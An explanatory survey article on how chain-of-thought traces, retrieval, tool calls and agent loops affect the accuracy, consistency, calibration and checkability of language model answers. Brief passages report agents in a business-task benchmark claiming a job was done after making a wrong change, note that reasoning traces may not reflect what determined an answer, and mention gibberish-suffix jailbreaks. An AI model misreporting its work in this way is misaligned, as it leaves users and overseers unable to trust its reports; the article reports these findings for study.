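# How reasoning traces, retrieval and tools affect the reliability of language model outputs

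## What are these scaffolds, and what does reliability mean?

A large language model is a neural network trained on very large collections of text to predict what text comes next. It can answer a question directly, but many of the systems people use today do more before answering. The model may write out intermediate steps, or ordinary software may fetch documents for it, do a calculation the model specifies, or run it in a loop of actions and results. A scaffold is anything added to the model's single pass from question to answer that shapes the answer.

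Scaffolds can make a model's answers right more often, and they can make wrong answers easier for the person relying on them to catch. People often call both effects "reliability", though one can occur without the other, sometimes within a single experiment.

### How a model writes, and what it reads

A language model reads and writes in tokens, each a word or part of a word. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token that could come next. The software running the model picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and feeds the longer text back into the model. This repeats for each token of the answer. *Large Language Models* (Türkoğlu, 2026) distinguishes this stage from training, which adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. The weights stay fixed while the model answers.

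The text that a model can take in at one time is its context window. It holds the question, any instructions from the developer, and every token the model has written so far. Since the weights do not move, most scaffolds work by changing what stands in this window. (A few work on the outputs instead, for instance by sampling many answers and keeping the commonest.)

A reasoning trace, which many papers call a chain of thought, is text that the model writes before its answer and then reads back as input. With retrieval, software searches an index or the web and adds the passages it finds to the model's input alongside the question. With a tool call, the model writes a structured request, and ordinary software carries it out and adds the result to the model's input as text. An agent is a model that uses tools in a loop, reading each result before producing the next step. Milletarì and Kundu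 (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, describe an agent as a model, its tools and a "harness", the program that runs the loop.

Many agents still run some version of the loop that Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) set out in *ReAct*. It has three kinds of text: thoughts, actions and observations. A thought is free prose that the model adds to its context window. It changes nothing outside the window and brings nothing back. An action, such as a search for a Wikipedia page, goes to outside software, and the reply comes back as an observation. In the original system, the reply to a search was the first five sentences of the page. The model then writes another thought with those sentences in view. The loop repeats until the model issues a "finish" action with its answer.

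These scaffolds appeared over about six years. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) added passages from a Wikipedia index of 21 million hundred-word chunks to a model's input. In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) trained models to write the steps of an algorithm into a "scratchpad" before giving the result. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) got similar behaviour without extra training by putting a few worked examples in the prompt. ReAct came out in October 2022. Reasoning models reached the public in September 2024 with OpenAI's o1-preview. Developers train these models to write long traces unasked, usually by rewarding outputs that succeed. Agents followed soon after. In February 2025 OpenAI released Deep Research, which searches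 the web in many steps and writes a report, and by April 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 could split one task among 300 sub-agents.

### One question, answered four ways

In an invented example, an office heater draws 1.5 kilowatts and runs six hours a day for the 90 days of winter. A replacement costs €400 and would use a third of the electricity. The tenants have the office for three more winters. What does the heater cost them each winter at their supplier's current rate, and should they replace it? Answering requires a fact (the rate), a calculation and a judgement. The supplier now charges 31 cents per kilowatt-hour, up from 24 when the model's training data ended.

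When the model answers directly, it has only the question in its context window. It gives the heater's cost near the start of the answer, so it has to do the whole calculation in the computation that produces a few tokens. It writes that the heater costs about €180 a winter and is not worth replacing, but a reader can't tell where the €180 came from.

With a reasoning trace, the model first writes out its calculation. The old heater uses 1.5 × 6 = 9 kilowatt-hours a day, or 810 over 90 days, which costs €194.40 at 24 cents per kilowatt-hour. The new heater would save two thirds of that, €129.60 a winter or €388.80 over three. This is less than the new heater's price, so the model advises keeping the old one. The arithmetic is correct, but the advice is wrong because the electricity rate is out of date. The trace shows the 24-cent rate, so a tenant with a recent bill can spot the error.

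With retrieval, software fetches the supplier's tariff page, which puts "31 cents" in the model's context window. The model writes out its steps again, but this time makes a multiplication error and gets €241.10 a winter instead of €251.10. Even with this error, the saving over three winters exceeds €400, so the model now correctly advises replacing the heater.

Finally, with the tariff page still in the window, the model writes a request to a calculator. The calculator returns €251.10 a winter and €502.20 saved over three winters, which would leave the tenants about €100 ahead. Neither the tariff page nor the calculator settles whether €100 is worth the trouble of buying and fitting a heater. The model produces that judgement by the same next-token prediction as before. The calculator also doesn't protect against a bad input. If the software had fetched the household tariff instead of the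 business one, the calculator would have done exact arithmetic on the wrong rate.

### Added computation and added information

The reasoning trace gave the model more room to work, while the tariff page gave it information it lacked. This difference explains much of what scaffolds can and cannot do.

Nye and colleagues note that a model has a fixed number of layers, so it does a fixed amount of computation before producing an output, however hard the problem. To solve 29 + 57, they had the model write the schoolbook steps in a scratchpad: 9 + 7 gives 6 and carry 1, then 2 + 5 + 1 gives 8, so the answer is 86. The model does further computation for each line, and the carried 1 stays in the context window, where the model can use it when producing later tokens. There are several competing explanations for why this raises accuracy. Everything in the scratchpad comes from the model itself, which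 is enough for a sum because the question already determines the answer.

By contrast, no pattern lets anyone infer a person's birthday. For facts like this, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) argue in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* that more thinking by a fixed model "cannot introduce new information" about the correct answer. The reasoning is that of the data-processing inequality, a standard theorem. If A is the correct answer to a given question, W is the model's weights and T is any text the model computes from them, then I(A; T) ≤ I(A; W), where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. A trace of any length therefore cannot reveal more about the birthday than the weights already hold.

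The theorem leaves open how much of the information in the weights reaches the output, and traces can increase that amount. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested three models whose reasoning can be switched on and off. They asked mostly simple factual questions, gave the models no documents to consult, and sampled up to a hundred answers to each question. With reasoning on, the models reached correct answers that were effectively out of reach without it. For one model, Qwen3-32B, the share of questions with at least one right answer nearly doubled in some cases. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) distinguishes facts that are missing from the weights from facts that are there but hard to reach by answering directly. A trace can help a model recall the second kind, but it can also introduce errors. Gekhman and colleagues found that traces containing invented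 facts were substantially likelier to end in a false answer. In the heater case, a trace might well have helped the model recall the old 24-cent rate, but it could not have produced a rate that the supplier set after training ended, except by a lucky guess.

Retrieval does not have that limit, as Lewis and colleagues showed by swapping the index their system searches. With a 2016 copy of Wikipedia, the system correctly named 70% of world leaders for 2016 but, according to Türkoğlu's summary of the same test, only 4% of those for 2018. Switching to a newer index changed the answers without retraining.

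Calculators don't fit neatly into this scheme. The product of 810 and 0.31 follows from the two numbers, so strictly it is no more "new information" than a scratchpad line. But the model did not produce it, and its correctness does not depend on the model's weights. For deciding how far to trust an answer, the calculator therefore belongs with the tariff page.

When Yao and colleagues introduced ReAct, they tested how outside information changes a model's errors, using PaLM-540B, a 2022 model. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that each need two or more Wikipedia passages, direct answers scored 28.7%, reasoning alone 29.4%, acting alone 25.7%, and the full loop of reasoning and acting 27.4%. On FEVER, where the task is to check a claim against Wikipedia, the full loop scored 60.9% and reasoning alone 56.3%. The scores differed modestly, but the kinds of failure differed far more. Yao and colleagues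 labelled 200 HotpotQA runs by hand, half of them correct. Hallucination, meaning a plausible statement that neither the supplied sources nor what the model learned supports, accounted for 56% of the failures with reasoning alone and none with the loop. Faulty reasoning, including runs that kept repeating the same steps, accounted for 47% of the loop's failures, against 16% with reasoning alone. Another 23% of the loop's failures came from searches that turned up nothing useful.

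### What it means for an answer to be reliable

In its simplest sense, reliability means accuracy, the share of answers that are correct. Most benchmarks report this figure, but it leaves out much about a system's reliability.

Accuracy doesn't show how consistent a system is. Because the software picks tokens partly at random, the same request can succeed on one run and fail on the next. Two measures describe this. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k separate attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. With k = 1, both equal ordinary accuracy. The three imaginary agents below have the same accuracy; the middle one's probabilities come from an example by Milletarì and Kundu.

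| How the agent behaves | pass@1 | pass@3 | pass^3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always succeeds on 35% of tasks, never on the rest | 35% | 35% | 35% |
| Succeeds 80% of the time on a quarter of tasks, 20% of the time on the rest | 35% | 61% | 13% |
| Succeeds 35% of the time on every task | 35% | 73% | 4% |

Testers estimate these probabilities from repeated runs. If a task succeeds c times in n runs, the estimate of pass^k is C(c, k) / C(n, k), the share of all groups of k runs that contain only successes. Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. The estimate of pass@k is 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k). With four successes in five runs, the estimate of pass^2 is 60%, while that of pass@2 is 100% because every pair of runs includes at least one success. Testers then average the estimates over tasks.

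Which measure matters depends on whether there is a way to tell which attempts succeeded. A programmer with a thorough test suite can run twenty attempts and keep one that passes. A customer asking for a refund needs the first attempt to work, so the system has to succeed consistently. To measure this consistency, Yao, Shinn and colleagues proposed pass^k, the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed, in *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark of simulated customer service. On its retail tasks, GPT-4o, then a leading model, succeeded on a single attempt about 61% of the time and on all eight of eight attempts about 25% of the time.

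Newer models score higher on such work, but the gap remains. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran a range of models twenty times on each of 507 business tasks. Qwen3.8-27B succeeded on 51.70% of single attempts, solved 89.35% of the tasks at least once, and solved only 10.93% every time. Claude Opus 5 led Kimi-K3 by about nine points on single attempts (66.50% against 57.37%), but by about thirty points on tasks solved all twenty times (47.53% against 17.60%). Single-attempt accuracy alone therefore badly understates the difference in reliability. Yet *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) finds that many papers report only this single-attempt rate (pass@1), too often from a single run.

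Consistency is not valuable on its own. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) scores consistency on each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the task's success rate, so an agent that always fails gets full marks, whereas pass^k gives it zero. The full marks are reasonable because a user can learn to avoid a task that always fails. The paper's account of reliability also includes robustness, such as giving the same result when a user rewords the request, and safety, meaning how much harm a failure does, though it scores safety separately. Across 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, the researchers found that overall reliability had improved far less than accuracy.

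A third sense of reliability concerns what happens when the model lacks the answer. A system that then outputs "I don't know" avoids giving its user a false answer, though the response doesn't count as correct. When a system states its confidence, Rabanser and colleagues apply two tests. Answers given with 80% confidence should be right about 80% of the time, and right answers should come with higher confidence than wrong ones. A system that attaches its average success rate to every answer passes the first test but fails the second.

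More reasoning can improve accuracy while making this third kind of reliability worse. Zhao and colleagues told most of their 14 models to answer only when sure and otherwise to say "I don't know", then sorted the replies into correct, incorrect and not attempted. On FRAMES, a set of questions that need several facts at once, the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b gained 3 to 5 points of accuracy when its reasoning effort went from low to medium. But its false answers also increased with longer reasoning, and more than 85% of the new ones were on questions it had previously not attempted. Someone who has to act on each answer without being able to check it might prefer the version that reasoned less and declined more often. The study tested models from 2025 and compared shorter with longer reasoning, so switching reasoning on at all could still help.

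The remaining part of reliability is checkability, which is how well a reader or a program can tell a correct answer from a wrong one using what the system shows. The €180 answer alone gave the tenants nothing to check. The trace showed the old rate, and the tariff page let them compare the rate with its source. But what a system shows can mislead. A trace may not reflect what determined the answer, and a correct answer may not have come from the document shown with it. On one benchmark, the system that Lewis and colleagues built correctly answered 11.8% of the questions for which no retrieved passage contained the answer, presumably from its weights.

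Checkability also depends on the verifier, which is whatever judges the answer. It may be the same model, another model, a test suite, a proof checker or a person. In the business tasks of Li and colleagues, a program compared the final state of the database with the state the task required. In about a tenth of the failed runs, averaged over models, the agent's change to a record went through but was wrong, for example because it updated the wrong customer's entry. In some of these runs, the agent reported that the job was done. The program caught these errors, but a customer who saw only the closing message would have had no reason to look further.

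## Why does writing out steps make answers more accurate?

In early experiments, writing out reasoning steps raised accuracy on some tasks by tens of percentage points, even though the steps gave the model no outside facts. The steps may help by giving the model more computation, or by leading it through connections that its training text covers well. Both explanations fit much of the evidence, but researchers have also found large gains from steps unrelated to the question.

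### The founding experiments

Nye and colleagues tested their scratchpad on long addition. They further trained models with 2 million to 1 billion weights on sums of up to eight digits. Above a certain size, the models that wrote out the carrying learned to add. The larger ones also got better at nine- and ten-digit sums, which were not in the training data. The models that gave the sum directly failed to learn the task even at the largest size.

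The researchers then asked a 137-billion-parameter model to predict the output of Python programs. In the scratchpad, the model wrote each line in the order the program would execute it, with the value of every variable afterwards. After further training, this raised accuracy on short artificial programs from 20% to 41.5%. On human-written programs, after training on 374 problems, the model got only 5.1% of test tasks right with the scratchpad, compared with 10.3% without it. When the researchers added 17,000 programs written by the model to the training data, along with the results of running them, the scratchpad score rose to 17.3% and the direct score fell to 5.1%. The model apparently needed many examples of good steps before writing them improved its accuracy.

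Wei and colleagues raised PaLM-540B's score on GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems, from 17.9% to 56.9% by including eight worked examples in the prompt. Models with fewer than about 100 billion parameters did not benefit and often wrote fluent but illogical steps. Replacing the steps with only the equation helped little on GSM8K. Replacing them with a row of dots as long as the equation, or putting them after the answer, worked about as well as answering directly. Because steps placed after the answer didn't help, it is unlikely that worked examples just help the model access relevant knowledge. The steps have to come before the answer, where the model can use them to produce it.

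Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, dropped the examples. They added "Let's think step by step" after the question, let the model write, and then prompted it again for the final answer. With text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model of the time, accuracy on the arithmetic set MultiArith rose from 17.7% to 78.7%. Eight examples without steps had raised it only to 33.8%. Accuracy depended heavily on the wording of the phrase. "Let's think" on its own scored 57.5%, "Don't think. Just feel." scored 18.8%, and "Abrakadabra!" scored 15.5%.

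### More computation, one step after another

Nearly all large language models are transformers, which have a fixed number of layers. Each layer can process every token in the context window at the same time, but it needs the output of the layer below. The number of layers therefore limits how many operations the model can do in sequence before it produces the next token. Writing out steps gets around this limit because the model runs through its layers again for each new token and can build on what it has already written.

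Suppose five cups stand in a row, A B C D E, and someone swaps positions 1 and 3, then 2 and 5, 3 and 4, 1 and 2, 4 and 5, and 2 and 4. Which cup ends up in the middle? A model that writes out the row after each swap gets CBADE, CEADB, CEDAB, ECDAB, ECDBA and EBDCA, and answers D. Each new row depends only on the previous row and one swap, so the work per row stays the same however many swaps there are.

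A model that answers without writing out steps has to combine all the swaps in a single pass through its layers. One layer could combine neighbouring swaps in pairs, the next could combine those pairs, and so on. Six swaps would then take three rounds, and a thousand would take ten. But the number of rounds still grows with the number of swaps, so a long enough sequence would need more rounds than the model's fixed number of layers allows.

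Complexity theory, which sorts problems by the resources they need, makes this precise. A transformer that answers at once can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. These are the problems that circuits of some fixed depth can solve however long the input gets, provided the number of gates grows no faster than a power of the input's length. The gates compute AND, OR, NOT and majority votes. A larger class, NC¹, allows the depth to grow with the logarithm of the input's length. If TC⁰ is really smaller than NC¹, as complexity theorists generally believe, then tracking five cups through any number of swaps lies outside TC⁰. (With four cups, a fixed depth is enough.)

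Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) show in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* that writing out steps can expand the range of problems a transformer can solve. The size of the gain depends on how quickly the number of steps grows with n, the length of the input.

| Tokens written before the answer | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Only problems in L, the class that a computer can solve with working memory proportional to log n |
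| Proportional to n | Every problem that a machine with a fixed number of states can solve, including the five cups with their 120 possible orders |
| Up to any fixed power of n | Exactly the class P, which a computer can solve in time bounded by a power of n |

In the proof, the transformer imitates a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on a tape. The transformer writes one token for each step of the machine, recording what the machine did, so t tokens are enough to reproduce t steps. To find the symbol at the machine's current place on the tape, it looks back through its own tokens for the last change made there. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) notes that a transformer with no limit on the number of tokens can simulate any Turing machine.

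Other theorems support this. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, had already shown that written steps let a transformer do arithmetic that it most likely can't do in a single pass. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, proved that with T written steps a transformer can compute anything that a circuit of T gates can, even if it rounds its numbers as real hardware does. They also trained transformers on four tasks, and found that modular addition, which can be done in parallel, needed few layers. Combining permutations, the mathematical form of the cup problem, needed either written steps or a great many layers.

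These theorems are about whether suitable weights exist, and training may not find them. Merrill and Sabharwal's positive results also assume an idealised attention mechanism (the part of a transformer that consults earlier tokens). The limits apply as problems grow indefinitely, so they don't explain why a model with dozens of layers would fail on six swaps. In one test, Kojima and colleagues asked text-davinci-002 to track three shuffled objects, which a fixed-depth circuit can do for any number of swaps. Direct answers scored 31.3%, about the same as guessing, and step-by-step answers scored 52.4%. Since the problem doesn't require written steps in principle, at least part of the gain must come from what the model had learned to do.

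### Links that the training text leaves out

In *Why think step by step?* (2023), Prystawski and colleagues look for the explanation in the training text. Their example is a question about the climate of France's capital. Plenty of text connects France with Paris and Paris with an oceanic climate, but less of it connects "the capital of France" directly with a climate. A model that first writes "the capital of France is Paris" can then rely on two connections that are common in its training text.

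Let x be the question, y the intermediate fact and z the answer. If x is related to z only through y, then P(z | x) = Σ P(y | x) P(z | y), summing over the possible values of y. A model can estimate both factors well even if x and z rarely appear together in its training data. Prystawski and colleagues tested this by training a language model on artificial data about networks of linked variables. Writing out the intermediate variables improved the model's estimates only when neighbouring variables had appeared together in the training samples.

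This explanation covers cases that the computational one doesn't. Going from France to Paris to the city's climate takes only two steps, so the model is unlikely to be short of layers. The explanation could also account for the three shuffled objects, since training text contains many single exchanges but few copies of any particular series of exchanges. But on its own it doesn't explain why the five-cup problem should keep getting harder without limit as the number of swaps grows, however much training data the model has seen.

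### Steps that make no sense

On either explanation, the written text should contain something specific to the question, such as the current order of the cups or the word "Paris". In *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024), Pfau, Merrill and Bowman removed that content by training small transformers to write a row of dots before answering. On artificial tasks, such as deciding whether a list contains three numbers that add up to zero, the dots could substitute for meaningful steps. This required specially designed training, which may be why the dots in Wei and colleagues' prompts didn't help.

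Dots hold no information, but each one gives the model another position at which to compute. This helps it check many combinations of three numbers in parallel, but helps much less with the cups, because a dot can't record their order. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) notes that a transformer stays within TC⁰ if the number of dots grows no faster than a power of the input's length. The paper also studies parity, or whether a string of 0s and 1s has an odd number of 1s. In a simplified transformer, the number of meaningful steps need only grow in proportion to the string's length, whereas the number of dots would have to grow faster than any power of that length. When the researchers trained a real transformer on parity, adding dots did not help it learn longer strings.

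Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University tested text that looked meaningful but concerned the wrong problem (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025, *Beyond Semantics*). They trained a network from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. The network had about 380 million parameters, and its design came from Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model. Each training example contained a maze, a trace and a correct path. The trace recorded a run of A*, a standard search algorithm, and listed each cell the algorithm considered, the cell's distance from the start and an estimate of its distance to the goal. Because A* follows exact rules, a program could check every line of the traces the network wrote.

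For a second set of models, the researchers shuffled the traces among the 500,000 mazes. Each maze kept its correct path but came with the record of a search through some other maze. They also trained a model on mazes and paths alone. The table gives the percentage of new mazes that each model solved. "Wilson" is the algorithm that generated one set of training mazes; the other set had randomly placed walls.

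| Training mazes and traces | Wilson mazes | Depth-first mazes | Random-wall grids | Caves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson, no traces | 10.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Wilson, correct traces | 79.9 | 54.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Wilson, swapped traces | 83.3 | 52.6 | 0.2 | 11.7 |
| Random-wall, correct traces | 40.8 | 19.9 | 56.2 | 62.1 |
| Random-wall, swapped traces | 45.8 | 29.0 | 89.1 | 95.4 |

Irrelevant traces worked about as well as correct ones for the Wilson models and far better for the random-wall models. None of the correct answers from the models with swapped traces followed a valid trace. In a smaller experiment, the researchers swapped only some of the traces. Accuracy fell when the two kinds were mixed and recovered as the swapped share approached 100%. The researchers took this to suggest that a consistent pattern matters more than a correct one.

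They then used reinforcement learning that rewarded the models for correct solutions. The accuracy of the random-wall model that had learned from correct traces rose from 56.2% to 89.1% on random-wall mazes, but the share of its correct answers with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. The corresponding Wilson model's traces stayed about 98% valid on Wilson mazes.

The maze results show that a trace can greatly raise accuracy without being a record of solving the problem. They do not show that a transformer can manage without serial computation. All the mazes were the same size, so the theorems do not rule out a solution in a fixed number of layers. A long irrelevant trace may also act like a row of dots, giving the network extra positions to work in. The path is also a written series of steps, because the network reads back each move before producing the next. The experiment doesn't separate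 these possibilities.

Valmeekam and colleagues got largely consistent results when they further trained Qwen3-8B, an ordinary language model, on the mazes. Beyond mazes, the same group found that Llama and Qwen models answered questions better after training on incorrect traces than on correct ones, provided the final answers were right. Another team got large improvements in mathematics and coding by training models on traces full of wrong calculations. But these were fairly small models learning from traces that researchers had deliberately corrupted. Every researcher interviewed for Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* accepted that negative findings from such models may not hold for the newest commercial ones.

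### Approximate retrieval

Kambhampati told Quanta Magazine that reasoning models perform "approximate retrieval" from their training text, which he places between pattern matching and reasoning, but closer to pattern matching. In his view, the intermediate tokens fill the context window with text that makes a good answer more likely to come next. He compares this to mumbling to yourself to jog your memory, where related words may help but the exact words hardly matter. *CoT is Not True Reasoning* (2025) similarly describes written steps as a constraint that leads a model to imitate patterns of reasoning from its training data.

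His group put the idea more formally in a position paper for a major machine-learning conference in 2026. For a task T, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, suppose that there is some additional text A for which

P(the model solves T given T + A) > P(the model solves T given T alone).

Training then teaches the model to write a suitable A for each task. The inequality can hold even if A makes no sense to a person. The group compares this to jailbreaks in which gibberish added to a prompt gets a model to produce material it would normally refuse to produce.

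In a position paper, Kambhampati and colleagues argue that researchers should stop calling the tokens a model writes before its answer "thoughts". They say the label encourages misplaced trust and sends research in unproductive directions, such as treating a longer trace as a sign of harder thinking. In one of their tests, a network trained on complex mazes often wrote extremely long traces for an empty grid, where the path is trivial. They accept that a trace may sometimes be readable as reasoning, and argue only that users can't rely on it. They exclude tool calls, which the receiving software must be able to interpret, and they don't object to studying how the tokens help the model. Whether a trace accurately reports how the model reached its answer is a separate question from why writing one raises accuracy.

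Much of this is compatible with the serial-computation explanation. The list of cup orders is added text that makes the right answer more likely, so it also satisfies the inequality. The theorems don't require readable steps either. Merrill, who proved some of them, told Quanta Magazine there was "no guarantee the chain of thought has to be meaningful in any sense". *State over Tokens* (2025) proposes treating the tokens as stored results that the model carries from one pass to the next, whatever they seem to mean in English. Those results don't have to be words. According to *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025), a transformer that feeds its internal numbers back through its layers can do any deterministic computation that written steps make possible, in the same number of rounds.

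The two explanations lead to different predictions about text that stores no intermediate results. If writing out steps helps by allowing more serial computation, such text should stop helping once a problem needs more successive steps than the model's layers can provide. Approximate retrieval gives no reason to expect that limit. The parity results with dots and Li and colleagues' permutation experiments both favour the serial explanation. A more direct test would train models on the five-cup problem with swapped traces, ask only for the final middle cup, and keep increasing the number of cup swaps. If models trained on these irrelevant traces stayed as accurate as models trained on correct ones, that would be strong evidence against the serial explanation.

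If models rely on approximate retrieval, their accuracy should fall on unfamiliar problems, even those that need no more steps. The theorems don't cover this because they don't describe what a model learns. The maze results support Kambhampati on this point. The Wilson model trained on correct traces solved none of the random-wall grids. In another test, a Wilson model trained on traces of 1,000 to 3,500 tokens solved 67.8% of new mazes in that range, but only 16.2% of those needing 4,000 to 4,500. The extra chances for error in longer traces don't seem to explain the whole drop, because a constant error rate per token would have put the second figure nearer 50%. The model had evidently not learned to carry out A* in general.

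Recent mathematical results are harder to explain with the retrieval hypothesis. In May 2026 a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question whose solution could not have been in its training text. Kambhampati answers that models learn what reasoning steps look like and stitch them together into a plausible result, which something else can then verify. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI says instead that the model "is reasoning like a human would", and points to its published chain of thought, although the published version was a rewritten summary. If stitching steps together can produce a new proof, "retrieval" has become a very broad term. Proponents of the hypothesis would need to specify which new problems a model should fail on before results like this could count for or against it.

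## Where does step-by-step reasoning help, and where does it hurt?

Writing out steps raises accuracy most on problems that take a series of exact operations, such as arithmetic and formal logic. It has done little for most commonsense questions, and on some tasks it makes answers worse. Some of the evidence comes from ordinary models prompted to write steps and some from reasoning models, and the two kinds of model can give different results.

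### Gains from prompting

Sprague, Yin and colleagues (*To CoT or not to CoT?*, 2024) searched 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences for experiments that compared step-by-step reasoning, prompted by chain-of-thought instructions, with direct answers. They found 1,218 such comparisons in 110 papers. Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, such as sorting words or finding the shortest path through a graph, 12.3 points on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, accuracy averaged 56.8% with step-by-step reasoning and 56.1% without it.

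The group then tested 14 models on 20 datasets and found the same pattern. Gains reached 66.9 points on GSM8K, the school word problems that Wei and colleagues had used. Tests of common sense and reading comprehension showed little or no difference, even though many of their questions take some thought. One question is where on a river an upright cup would catch water on a sunny day. A person can work out that the answer is a waterfall, but there is no agreed formal system for doing so. The gains on MMLU, a collection of exam questions from many subjects, came mainly from mathematics. As much as 95% of the total gain came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or in the model's output.

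Sprague and colleagues tested which part of the work written steps improve. They had models write a plan for each problem, as a short program or a set of logical statements, and then either answer at once or work through the plan in writing. On many datasets, most of the gain came from working through the plan rather than from having one, which fits the serial-computation explanation. Passing the plan to ordinary software usually worked better than either method, so written steps help most on problems where better tools often exist.

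### Why the prompt lost its value

By 2025, many models were writing out reasoning steps without being asked. In *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) measured what asking for those steps still added. They used the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, a PhD-level multiple-choice test in biology, physics and chemistry, and asked each question 25 times per prompt.

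For models without built-in reasoning, the prompt "Think step by step" generally beat an instruction to answer directly. The average gain ranged from 4.4% (not statistically significant) for GPT-4o-mini to 13.5% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. But the prompt also made some models less consistent, with occasional mistakes on questions they would otherwise have answered correctly every time. The share of questions that Gemini 1.5 Pro got right all 25 times (an estimate of pass^25) fell by 17.2%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rose by 10.1%.

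Prompting reasoning models to think step by step raised average accuracy by 2.9% for o3-mini and 3.1% for o4-mini, but lowered it by 3.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Responses took 20% to 80% longer. These models have already learned to write a reasoning trace without being asked. Older models also usually wrote some steps when given no instruction, so part of the prompt's apparent benefit came from comparing it with an instruction that suppressed those steps.

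These small gains are no measure of what built-in reasoning is worth. That takes a comparison of the same model with its reasoning switched on and off, and recent results vary by task:

- In *HalluWorld* (2026), which includes questions about long records of computer terminal sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 79.2% without reasoning and 86.2% at the highest setting.
- In *BrainBench* (2026), a test of common sense, reasoning helped with questions about what a speaker really meant. It hurt on some trick questions and simple physics problems, where the first answer was sometimes right.
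- *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) found that sources with spurious figures influenced four models about as much as sources with a plausible method. Switching reasoning on made no difference to this weakness.

With some of the newest models, turning reasoning on no longer guarantees that the model will reason. *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder* (2026) tested two Claude models on pictures, with reasoning allowed at high effort. Haiku 5.5 reasoned in 99% of calls, but Sonnet 5.5 did in only 31%. Comparing Sonnet's results with reasoning on and off would therefore mostly mean comparing two sets of direct answers.

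### Tasks on which deliberation also hurts people

Psychologists have found that putting thoughts into words can make people worse at certain tasks. *Mind Your Step (by Step)* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2024) adapted six of these tasks for language models. On three of them, writing out reasoning steps made nearly all the models perform worse too.

In one task, models saw 15 strings of letters that followed hidden rules and had to judge whether a new string followed the same rules. People can often do this without being able to explain how. When GPT-4o wrote out its reasoning, its accuracy fell from 87.5% to 64.4%, where guessing would score 50%. Seven of the eight models tested with and without written steps did worse with them. The most quoted figure is a 36.3-point gap between the reasoning model o1-preview and GPT-4o answering directly, but these are different models, so reasoning may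 not explain all of the gap.

In another task, models had to match a face to one of five pictures that all fitted the same verbal description. All six models scored lower when they wrote out their reasoning step by step, although one of the drops was not statistically significant.

The third task shows most clearly how step-by-step reasoning can hurt. Models had to sort ten vehicles into two groups, with feedback after each guess and up to 15 passes through the list. One feature predicted the right group 80% of the time, but each vehicle also had a unique licence plate. When GPT-4o answered directly, it learned the whole list in 2.9 passes on average. When it reasoned step by step, it needed 12.5 passes and typically got stuck at eight out of ten, probably because it kept applying the 80% rule, which was easy to state. When the researchers told it to match the licence plates, the difference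 disappeared.

Models did not follow the human pattern on the other three tasks. People choose worse apartments after deliberating over dozens of facts they saw only briefly, but a model can reread every fact in its context window, and most models chose better when they reasoned step by step. People get worse at spotting a contradiction between two statements after explaining how both could be true. On one dataset, reasoning raised GPT-4o's score on this task from 53.2% to 93.9%, perhaps because its training text contains so much formal logic. On a task about tilting cups of water, where people do better by imagining the movement, step-by-step reasoning made no significant difference to models' performance.

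Human difficulty is therefore a useful warning when it comes from the limits of language, but not when it comes from poor memory or a lack of training in logic. Despite the mixed results, the approach was good at finding failures. Liu and colleagues drew 100,000 random samples from the comparisons that Sprague's group had collected, and none showed as large an average drop as Liu and colleagues' own six tasks.

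### When longer traces lower accuracy

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, looked for tasks on which reasoning models do worse the longer they reason. In some tests they set a reasoning budget. In others they left the length of the reasoning to the model, collected five answers to each question and sorted them by that length.

The simplest questions in one study told the model that it had, for example, an apple and an orange, and asked how many fruits it had. Irrelevant probabilities or snippets of code separated the statement from the question. The answer was always two. With little or no reasoning, Claude Opus 4 was almost always right, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% as its reasoning traces grew longer. With five distractions, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from about 70% in its shortest answers to about 30% in its longest. OpenAI's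 o3 was steadier, but it did badly when a trivial question resembled a famous paradox. Adding distractions then improved its accuracy, apparently by making the paradox harder to recognise.

The researchers also asked models to predict students' grades from their habits. Study time was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.73. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its predictions depended less on study time and more on sleep and stress. Including some students' actual grades in the prompt largely fixed this. On standard arithmetic benchmarks, longer reasoning did no such harm.

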